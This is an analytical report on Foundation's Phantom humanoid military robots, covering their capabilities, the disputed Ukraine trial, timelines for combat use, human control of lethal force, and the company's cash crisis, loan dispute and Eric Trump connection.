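The MK-1 walks at up to 1.7 metres per second, or nearly 4 miles an hour. How much it can carry is less certain, because in 2026 Foundation's website listed both 40 kilograms (88 pounds) and 20 kilograms (44 pounds), and Antipov gives 23 to 27 kilograms. The MK-1 that the BBC's reporter saw in San Francisco had no battery, and its hands lacked strength and dexterity.

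During TIME's visit in February, a Phantom robot collapsed more than once with what the magazine called "an almighty crash". The founders did not flinch, which suggests that they were used to it. Falls are normal when engineers are developing a walking robot, but at the front they would be a serious problem for a machine that can't get up. A soldier would have to go out and retrieve the 176-pound robot, facing the kind of danger it is supposed to remove.

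The MK-2's specifications address many of these faults. Its IP67 rating means it keeps out dust and can survive a short time under shallow water. Crews can replace damaged joints on the spot, and Pathak says the materials and components cost half as much as the MK-1's. Foundation missed its April launch date by about seven months, but the load it announced is higher than either figure it had promised earlier.

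A sustained load of 200 pounds is three times what Boston Dynamics claims for Atlas. The difference may lie in how the robots hold the weight, since Antipov says the MK-2 has to keep its load close to its body. The torque on the shoulders is the weight multiplied by its distance from the joint. A load of 90 kilograms held 20 centimetres away produces about 176 newton-metres, or 88 for each shoulder, and Foundation's website lists 119 for the shoulder of the MK-1. At half a metre, the same load produces about 220 for each shoulder. Pathak says the new joints perform more than 1.5 times as well as the old ones. If that applies to torque, each shoulder would manage about 180, enough to carry the load against the chest but not to lift it from the back of a truck at arm's length. This rough estimate ignores balance and the weight of the arms, which would make both tasks harder.

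The MK-2's battery holds 3 kilowatt-hours. To last four to six hours, the robot can use an average of only 500 to 750 watts, and heavy work would drain the battery sooner. Heavy lifting halves Atlas's battery life. If it did the same to the MK-2's, the robot would have two or three hours to get somewhere, do its job and come back. IHMC's Robert Griffin told the BBC that runtime is "plaguing every humanoid company" and that six hours would be very impressive.

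Foundation has released recordings of the MK-2 lifting weights on a test stand and working in water and dust. Antipov notes that no independent test has confirmed that the robot can carry its maximum load in bad weather. The company does not plan to start series production until early 2027.

### The trial in Ukraine

Foundation describes the two MK-1s it sent to Ukraine as the first known deployment of humanoid robots in a combat theatre. Accounts of their use there differ. TIME reported in March that they would first support frontline reconnaissance. In May Pathak told CNBC that the tests had focused on logistics in hazardous areas and had proved that the robots could make supply pickups that now endanger soldiers. eWeek had written in February that the robots in Ukraine would not carry weapons, but in June the BBC reported Pathak as saying that weaponisation was part of the testing there.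 Foundation may have changed its plans between February and June, or "weaponisation" may refer to work other than arming the robots.

Pathak told CNBC that the US government backed the tests and that Ukrainian officials took part, but the Ukrainian press coverage does not independently confirm this. Levytska's *Two humanoid soldier robots delivered to Ukraine by US company* takes the news of the delivery from TIME. *US start-up plans to send new humanoid military robots to Ukraine* relies on CNBC, although its publisher, the state news agency Ukrinform, could presumably have asked the defence ministry. Militarnyi's article, whose headline mentions "limited suitability", draws on the same CNBC report and on general drawbacks of humanoids, not on a verdict from the Ukrainian army. None of the three articles quotes a Ukrainian soldier or official who worked with the robots.

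The most believable results from the trial in Ukraine are the unflattering ones. InternetUA's *Випробування в Україні допомогли вдосконалити робота Phantom MK2* (2026) reports that the robots needed stronger joints, longer battery life and the ability to get up after a fall. Engineers could have guessed most of this without a battlefield trial, but the trial may have helped them decide what to fix first, and the MK-2 addresses all three problems. An army deciding what to buy would also need to know how many loads the robots delivered, how far they walked, how often they failed, and whether a person was steering them. That information is missing, so nobody can compare a Phantom with the wheeled robots that already do the same work.

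Foundation also said it would send MK-2s to Ukraine in 2026. InternetUA's account, published on 24 November, mentions only the original pair.

### How soon a robot could go through the door

In May, Pathak hoped to have robots with the US military, and in front-line areas if necessary, within 12 to 18 months. That would be between May and November 2027, only months after production of the MK-2 is due to begin. Colby Adcock, who runs Scout AI and sits on the board of the humanoid maker Figure AI, thought in March that humanoids were "probably a couple years out" from combat. Both men have a financial interest in the use of robots in war.

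WIRED found wider disagreement among roboticists. One who knows Foundation, and who asked for anonymity to protect business relationships, said that going through a door first is "where soldiers still die". The roboticist cited Fallujah, where American troops searched building after building in 2004, but mistakenly placed the battle in the first Gulf War. The roboticist considered a robot for this task "so close to feasible" that they were surprised not to see one in the field already.

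Griffin was far more doubtful, though he is not hostile to the company. He led a project that involved Boardwalk and served as a technical adviser. He told WIRED that building "an actual human soldier" raises problems across all of robotics. He gave the BBC the example of a robot that has to jump through a window of unknown height, land on uneven ground and immediately find its way around an unfamiliar room. He also said soldiers had easily fooled AI systems with tricks such as turning somersaults or putting cardboard boxes over their heads.

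Rodney Brooks, a professor emeritus at MIT and one of the field's pioneers, expects it to take more than a decade for humanoids to work reliably in complex, unfamiliar places. Someone would first have to demonstrate a robot in the laboratory that can handle many kinds of terrain and buildings, rubble on stairs, and blocked doors. Going from a solid demonstration to a first deployment, he said, "is always at least 10 years".

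These forecasts concern different machines, so they conflict less than they seem to. The anonymous roboticist was talking about a robot that might handle one dangerous moment under remote control, while Griffin and Brooks were talking about one that can cope with whatever it finds inside. Remote control of the Phantom already exists in some form. In *Humanoid robots headed to war*, Orrall went to San Francisco to try steering one for the technology site CNET. But remote control needs a reliable radio link, which Russian jamming often breaks in Ukraine.

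Humanoid robots have recently improved more at walking than at handling objects. They can now do parkour and kung fu, but WIRED notes that they often need special training for each kind of terrain and that handling objects, including picking up a gun, remains a major unsolved problem. Boston Dynamics says Atlas can walk to a purpose-built charging station and swap its own battery without human help. Foundation says its new control software, Cortex II, can learn some tasks from only 60 demonstrations. If so, a team could teach a Phantom to put an explosive charge on a standard door in a day or two, but the robot might not be able to cope with a barricaded door.

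Foundation also says its MK-1s helped build more than 24,000 cars in 2025 (刘, 2026, *特朗普之子入局机器人赛道，联手AMD造人形机器人*). A robot can help with every car on a production line by repeating one movement, so this is better evidence that the robots can work for long periods than that they are skilled.

On this evidence, a remotely operated robot that breaches doors could plausibly arrive within a few years, but Pathak's date for front-line use looks much too early for a robot that works without an operator. Brooks's ten-year rule may be too slow for wartime, because armies under pressure accept equipment that a factory would reject, and Ukraine's drones improved much faster than the rule allows for. But those drones were cheap enough to lose by the thousand while their makers learned, and a robot that costs $150,000 or more is too expensive to lose in such numbers.

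### Human control of lethal force

Foundation's policy on who decides to shoot has become less strict since 2025. In November of that year, the company said its robots would not be autonomous and that human operators would make the final decision to fire, according to Electronics360's *Humanoid robot soldier brings Star Wars-style sci-fi to the battlefield* (2025). By May 2026, Pathak told CNBC that some armed uses would still require human confirmation, but that the robot would have to decide by itself in certain urgent situations. In June, he told the BBC that humans should approve lethal force except where firing without approval might prevent a catastrophe, and that he could see cases where approval mattered less. At the MK-2's launch, the stated position was again that a human makes the final decision. Almost everything in an infantry fight is urgent, so a policy with exceptions for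 urgency would prevent few autonomous decisions to fire.

No armed Phantom is in service. Politis' *Humanoid Combat Robots Could Deploy as Soon as 2027* reports that Pathak told Euronews in July that he expected to start testing weapons on the robots "as early as next year".

The Pentagon's 2023 directive on autonomous weapons requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", which need not mean that a person approves each shot. TIME described the rules as stricter, writing that they let automated systems engage only with a human's approval.

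Jennifer Kavanagh, who also worries that robots would make wars easier to start, doubts that human approval would last. "It's a slippery slope," she told TIME, because the appeal of taking people out of the decision is "extremely high" and neither side in a war can see what the other's machines are allowed to do. Some Ukrainian drones already pick targets and fire on their own when jamming cuts the link to the operator. A Phantom that lost contact inside a building would also have to either stop or act alone, possibly with civilians in the next room.

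Nicole van Rooijen, who directs the campaign group Stop Killer Robots, objects to all such weapons but finds humanoids "extra worrying". She fears that people who get used to friendly robots at work and at home may misread an armed one as safe. She wants international rules to slow the arms race. LeBlanc drew the opposite conclusion from the same rivalry, saying that nobody in China was having a moral debate about robots in combat. If American officials accept that argument for buying the robots, they will find it hard to reject the same argument for letting the robots fire without permission.

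## Foundation's finances and what Eric Trump's name has brought it

Foundation does not expect to start series production of the MK-2 until early 2027, so in 2026 it has relied on investors to pay its staff. With few sales to show, it has to persuade investors that sales will come, and some may think a president's son can help bring them in. But by 7 December 2026, nine months after TIME revealed Eric Trump's role, there was no sign that Foundation had closed the funding round it wanted, and most of its employees were waiting for their November pay.

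### The search for money

Reuters' *S. Korean firm plans $150 mil. lifeline for Eric Trump-backed robot maker* (2026) reports that Foundation has raised a total of $11 million, citing the data firm PitchBook, and lists Tribe Capital, Defined and Gaingels among the investors. Pathak had announced the same amount in August 2024, so PitchBook's total seems to leave out money raised since then, including whatever Eric Trump paid for his shares. The Next Web's estimate of roughly $21 million is probably closer.

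According to CNBC, Pathak had been trying since January or earlier to raise several hundred million dollars from investors, at a price that would value Foundation at $3 billion. Economy Media, which summarises CNBC's reporting, also cites The Next Web's figure of $500 million, about 24 times that site's estimate of what Foundation had raised. Wilkins calls Foundation a $3.4 billion company, but no report identifies an investor who has bought shares at close to that valuation.

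Eric Trump invested in January at the earliest, and Pathak may have settled on the $3 billion asking price before then, so the price is poor evidence of what Trump's name was worth to Foundation. The fundraising round is better evidence, because it was still open in mid-November, seven months after Trump praised the company on national television. Having him as an advisor could not resolve prospective investors' worries about how Pathak governed Foundation. CNBC reported those worries, which included the fact that Pathak was the only director.

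Foundation could not cover its costs from its own income either. The research company Sacra describes a business in which factory robots bring in recurring revenue, while defence contracts fund advanced abilities that later help industrial customers. But Foundation had deployed only about ten humanoids by September. At the $100,000 a year Pathak says industrial customers pay, ten leases would bring in $1 million a year. *Chief Designer*, a job listing on Simplify, gives the company's size as 51 to 200 people. Even with 51 employees earning an average of $100,000, Foundation would spend more than $5 million a year on salaries alone.

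### AMD and Homeland Security

The AMD partnership, which Foundation announced on 23 July, is the only one of its big prospects in 2026 to have become an agreement. It gives Foundation processors for the MK-2 and an association with a well-known manufacturer. But Foundation is AMD's customer, so the deal would not by itself bring in cash. There is no evidence that Eric Trump arranged the deal, but he did get the attention. The headline of 刘's Chinese report is about Trump's son entering the robotics business and joining AMD to build humanoids, and it doesn't mention Foundation.

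The border plan has not moved beyond talks. Pathak has said that Foundation was talking to the Department of Homeland Security, but by August the department had no pilots or active prime contracts with the company. Wilkins writes that Foundation has a close relationship with federal procurement officials that is hard to separate from Eric Trump's involvement. That relationship, if it exists, did not lead to a sale in this case, and nobody has reported that he took part in the talks.

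| Prospect | Stage by 7 December 2026 | Evidence that Eric Trump helped |
|---|---|---|
| Funding round at about $3 billion | No completed round known | None, apart from his own investment |
| AMD partnership | Announced in July | None |
| Border patrols for Homeland Security | Talks, with no pilot or prime contract by August | None |
| $150 million from Base Group | Base was considering it in November | His family's ties to Base, but no account of an introduction |

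### Base Group's $150 million

Base Group is a South Korean conglomerate that has done business with the Trump family for years. In November, Pathak told staff in emails seen by Reuters that he expected Base Group to invest $150 million in Foundation. That would be about seven times what Foundation has raised, if The Next Web's total is correct. He also described a joint venture that would supply aluminium for the robots and lithium for their batteries. "This is a long-term partnership and not just a financing event," he wrote on 12 November.

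A spokesperson for Base confirmed only that it was considering an investment, "recognizing the long-term value and growth potential of humanoid robotics", and did not answer further questions. According to Faisal, Pathak told employees that the money could arrive as early as December or January, and that he was seeking a bridge loan to keep Foundation going until then. Pathak had discussed the loan with three or four venture firms, including Tribe Capital. A Foundation release of 7 December announces new directors and advisors but does not mention Base.

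This is the most plausible case of Eric Trump's name bringing Foundation money. Base's ties to the Trump family are older than Foundation. By 2017, one of Base's subsidiaries had agreed to import wine from Trump Winery. Kang (2026), in *Base Group faces scrutiny over Trump ties*, reports that Base's chairman, Kim Sung-jip, attended the president's second inauguration in January 2025 and later met Eric Trump at the family's golf club in Doral, Florida. In February 2026, Base hosted Eric Trump at its headquarters in Seoul, around the time he joined Foundation. In August, the Trump Organization announced that it was building a golf course in South Korea with Base.

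Base could have approached several American humanoid startups. It chose Foundation, which Eric Trump part-owns and advises. He is also executive vice president of the Trump Organization, Base's golf partner, so he probably had something to do with the choice. He might have introduced Kim to Pathak, or Kim might have noticed the company because of him. But no source says that either happened, and spokespeople for Trump and the Trump Organization did not reply to Reuters.

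Pathak gave staff a commercial explanation, saying that Kim saw humanoid robots as the best answer to labour shortages across Base's businesses and regarded Foundation as "the company doing it right". That is a sensible reason for a manufacturer to invest in robotics, but the proposed supply of aluminium is a less obvious fit. Kang says Base's aluminium affiliate, Korea Aluminium, makes foil for medicine packets and ice cream cones, which is very different from the material a 195-pound robot's frame would need.

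US officials also accuse Korea Aluminium of getting round duties on Chinese-made aluminium, and a preliminary ruling by the Commerce Department could raise the tariff on its exports to 105.8%. During the dispute, Base paid $2 million to the president's business. The president disclosed the payment in June 2026, describing it as a non-refundable development fee connected with a letter of intent. Senators Elizabeth Warren, Richard Blumenthal and Andy Kim wrote to Base's chairman to ask whether the payment was an attempt to buy influence over the tariffs.

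Base said the payment was for a golf course it had not yet announced, and the Trump Organization's announcement in August supports that account. In a report that ChinaTechNews reposted as *Trump paid $2m by South Korean company facing trade investigation* (2026), The New York Times found no evidence that the president or his family had approached US officials on behalf of Base or Korea Aluminium.

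An investment in Foundation would raise the senators' question again over a sum 75 times as large. The money would go to the company, not the president, but it might save the value of his son's shares. Critics have mostly suspected the Pentagon of helping Foundation to please the president. Here a foreign company that wants something from Washington would be helping Foundation, possibly for the same reason, and the Pentagon's inspector general would have no obvious authority over it.

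### Production targets and unpaid suppliers

A valuation of $3 billion makes sense only if Foundation is going to build a great many robots. By September it had about ten in use, a thousandth of the 10,000 it had planned to make in 2026. According to Focal News, its founders now talk about moving to a larger site and producing 5,000 in 2027, half the original target and a year later. Simplify refers to factory plans from October 2026, the month Foundation stopped paying its staff, for 5,000 robots a year, rising to 50,000 the next.

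Foundation has had trouble with a plan much smaller than its targets. In 2025 it ordered $2.2 million of components from Baro Studio, a South Korean manufacturer, to build 100 robots. In August 2026 Baro sued in San Francisco for $1.25 million in unpaid manufacturing costs. If that sum all relates to the same order, Foundation had paid for less than half of the order. LeBlanc's lawsuit alleges that Foundation owes around $7 million to suppliers and others, which would be about a third of what it is thought to have raised.

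Foundation had also saved some design work. CNBC reported that the company based the MK-1 on Alex, the humanoid it got through Boardwalk. The Navy had helped fund Alex, so public research money may have contributed to the Phantom, though indirectly and before Eric Trump arrived.

### The missed payrolls

Most of what is public about the crisis comes from CNBC, which relied largely on people with direct knowledge of the company. The crisis first showed in August, when Foundation could not cover its payroll until an existing investor lent it money. Employees received their last regular pay on 15 October. Foundation missed payroll on 30 October and again in mid-November.

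Pathak's emails to staff were optimistic. "My read, given where Base is, this is a timing issue," he wrote on 8 November, adding that it was "not an existential one for the company". He was treating Base's money as nearly certain when Base would say only that it was considering an investment. Faisal (2026) reports in *Robot-Soldier Startup Foundation Erupts in Founder Lawsuit* that Foundation later paid a month of back wages and then missed November's payroll for most workers.

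On 20 November employees learned that they had been without health insurance since October. Foundation's memo blamed Rippling, the company that administered its payroll and benefits. Rippling told CNBC that it warns and then drops clients that fail to meet their payroll and benefits obligations for several months. This suggests that the cover ended because Foundation had not paid. Foundation offered staff coverage for November under COBRA, which lets workers keep a group health plan by paying the premiums themselves. It promised to reimburse them, but staff who had gone a month without wages would still have to pay the premiums first.

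CNBC's sources also said that Foundation kept hiring during the crisis and that some of the new employees had never received their full pay. The sources alleged that human resources staff had threatened to fire workers who complained to the state of California about their wages.

### The loan for a house

On 14 November CNBC reported that Pathak had borrowed $4.6 million from Foundation and, according to people familiar with the matter, had used it to buy a home. Property records show that a company with Pathak as its sole principal bought a house in Sausalito, near San Francisco, for $4.6 million in October 2025.

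The loan almost certainly dates from 2025, not 2024 as Economy Media reports. LeBlanc's complaint says Pathak authorised it in August 2025, and Pathak told his staff that it dated from that month, though the two men disagree about nearly everything else. The August date also fits the purchase of the house two months later.

Pathak has called the money a short-term loan. He told employees that it "had no relationship to the current cash situation", that he had put his own money into Foundation, and that he draws only a nominal salary. He may be right that the loan did not cause the crisis, since a company with Foundation's wage bill and almost no revenue would probably have run short anyway, only later. But he still owed the money when LeBlanc pressed him for it in November 2026, and repaying it would have eased the shortage. The loan exceeded the combined value of Boardwalk's four government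 contracts. Its interest rate and repayment date are not public, so outsiders can't tell whether "short-term" was a fair description after more than a year.

Accounts also differ on whether investors knew about the loan. Economy Media, citing other outlets, says existing investors were aware of it. LeBlanc alleges that Pathak did not disclose it to investors or mention it when raising money. Both accounts could be partly true if Pathak told some early backers but not the people he approached later. Eric Trump bought his shares several months after the loan, so if LeBlanc is right, Trump may not have known about it.

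### LeBlanc's dismissal and lawsuit

LeBlanc wanted Pathak to repay the loan and asked Foundation's in-house lawyer for the paperwork. Pathak dismissed LeBlanc on 25 November. Faisal, citing Business Insider, says the dismissal letter alleged "embezzlement, misappropriation or fraud" but described no specific incident. Five days later Foundation dismissed the four employees in Los Angeles who reported to LeBlanc. Pathak said the company was moving their work to San Francisco.

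LeBlanc filed his suit on 2 December. He alleges wrongful termination, defamation, unpaid wages and retaliation against a whistleblower, and he calls Pathak a "serial fraudster" who misled investors. He says the dismissal puts his shares at risk, and he denies the accusations in the letter. Foundation says it dismissed him for cause after an internal investigation into "documented conduct", and that it is confident in its defence. No court has ruled on these claims.

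Neither side is impartial. LeBlanc was Foundation's president when it made the promises he now suggests are misleading, and he has money at stake. Pathak was the only director, so he was in charge of the company when it investigated LeBlanc, who was questioning Pathak's loan. If Foundation has documents showing that LeBlanc embezzled money, it can produce them in court. So far it has not said publicly what he is supposed to have done.

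An earlier dispute slightly supports LeBlanc's account of his shares. Foundation dismissed its chief robotics engineer, Brandon Shrewsbury, without cause in December 2025, six weeks before his first year of stock options would have vested. Shrewsbury went to court in July 2026 to seek arbitration over $100,000 in severance and expenses. In a February text message included in the court file, Foundation's head of people apologised to him for the delay and said the payment was waiting for Pathak's approval. The delay could mean that the company was already short of cash, or only that Pathak was slow to approve the payment.

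Foundation has since made changes that address some of the investors' complaints. Its new directors are Chebotarev, whom the company calls its largest investor, and Richie Mathews, an outside executive. Mathews will oversee finance, look for a permanent chief financial officer and prepare a financial plan for 2027. He also wants to add independent directors. These steps are sensible, but companies normally take them before seeking $3 billion valuations. Chebotarev said the board was "unified in support" of Pathak, who is one of its three members and still owns most of the shares.

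### What an investor could have known

When Eric Trump bought his shares, he could have read about the 2024 collapse of Synapse, Pathak's previous company, though he could not have foreseen the missed payrolls. The collapse left more than 100,000 Americans without access to about $265 million in deposits, and a bankruptcy trustee said up to $96 million of customers' money was missing. The federal Consumer Financial Protection Bureau later sued Synapse, which led to a $55 million relief fund.

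Pathak blamed Evolve Bank & Trust, one of Synapse's partner banks, and Evolve blamed Synapse. A federal grand jury examined possible criminal misconduct at Synapse, but the report about that inquiry did not name Pathak, and he has not been charged with anything. Synapse's failure does not prove that he acted dishonestly, but it was a good reason to ask who was checking Foundation's accounts. In early 2026 that job fell to a board whose only member was Pathak.

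The second warning came in June 2024, when General Motors denied Foundation's claims to have its support. Anyone deciding whether to invest in 2026 could have found the denial in a few minutes. Foundation's marketing materials listed a $300 million order, which would have paid for 3,000 robots for a year at the company's current lease price, an extraordinary amount of business for a two-month-old startup.

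More recent claims have had similar problems. Foundation says it sent two robots to Ukraine, but Craig Smith, a journalist who accompanied the team, told Focal News that the robots never crossed the border. Ukraine's defence technology agency, Brave1, confirmed that no demonstrations had taken place. LeBlanc then wrote in an email that he "didn't mean to suggest we'd actually delivered a demo". This badly undermines Pathak's statement in May that tests in Ukraine had proved the robots could collect supplies. It also casts doubt on later accounts of what Foundation learned there, most of which depend on the company.

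Seeing the robot in person might also have given a buyer doubts, since an MK-1 failed to load mortar shells in 15 minutes during a visit in July.

### Eric Trump's response

Eric Trump has made no known public comment on the crisis. He did not respond to CNBC's questions in November, and his spokespeople did not respond to Reuters. There are no reports that he has given up his position or sold his shares.

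In April, Eric Trump vouched for Pathak on television, saying that beating China in humanoid robots was "exactly what Sankaet is doing, and he's doing a phenomenal job." By then, Pathak had owed Foundation $4.6 million for eight months. Eric Trump may not have known about the debt, but an advisor should ask about a company's finances before recommending its chief executive on television.

Before November, Eric Trump's spokesperson told the Financial Times that he had "no involvement" in Foundation's management, operations, strategic decisions or government contract work. This is harder to excuse than the Trump Organization's general statement in August about the brothers' investments, because he is Foundation's chief strategy advisor. The statement could charitably mean that he offers advice and leaves the decisions to Pathak. If so, he is not responsible for the payroll or the loan, but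 he also can't take much credit for Foundation's business, and his known contribution is limited to his own investment and the publicity.

### Political favour and an empty bank account

Foundation's shortage of money is reasonable evidence against large-scale favouritism. If officials had been steering large sums to the company to please the president, it would probably not have run out of money for wages in October. The Pentagon can act quickly for a company it wants to support, and it promised Vulcan Elements $620 million after a request from the White House. About 1% of that would have cleared all the debts LeBlanc alleges Foundation owes. No federal rescue has appeared, and Foundation has looked for help from venture firms and a conglomerate in Seoul.

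It is weak evidence about smaller favours. A research contract pays for particular work, not a company's general debts, and money that comes through IHMC reaches the institute first. An official could have extended one of these contracts for Eric Trump's sake without helping Foundation meet its payroll. A badly run company can also receive favours and still run out of money. After Warren and Garcia began asking questions in the spring, officials may also have become more cautious about Foundation.

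The crisis has also made the conflict of interest worse. Eric Trump stood to gain from a new contract when Foundation looked as if it might be worth $3 billion, but now he could lose his whole investment without one. An official considering ending Foundation's work has to wonder whether the decision will put a company partly owned by the president's son out of business.

For now, the decision to watch is whether the Commerce Department grants Korea Aluminium relief from its tariffs. If Base invests $150 million and the relief follows, officials will need to show that they had good reasons under trade law. If Base invests and the tariffs stay, Pathak's explanation that Kim simply wants the robots will be easier to believe.
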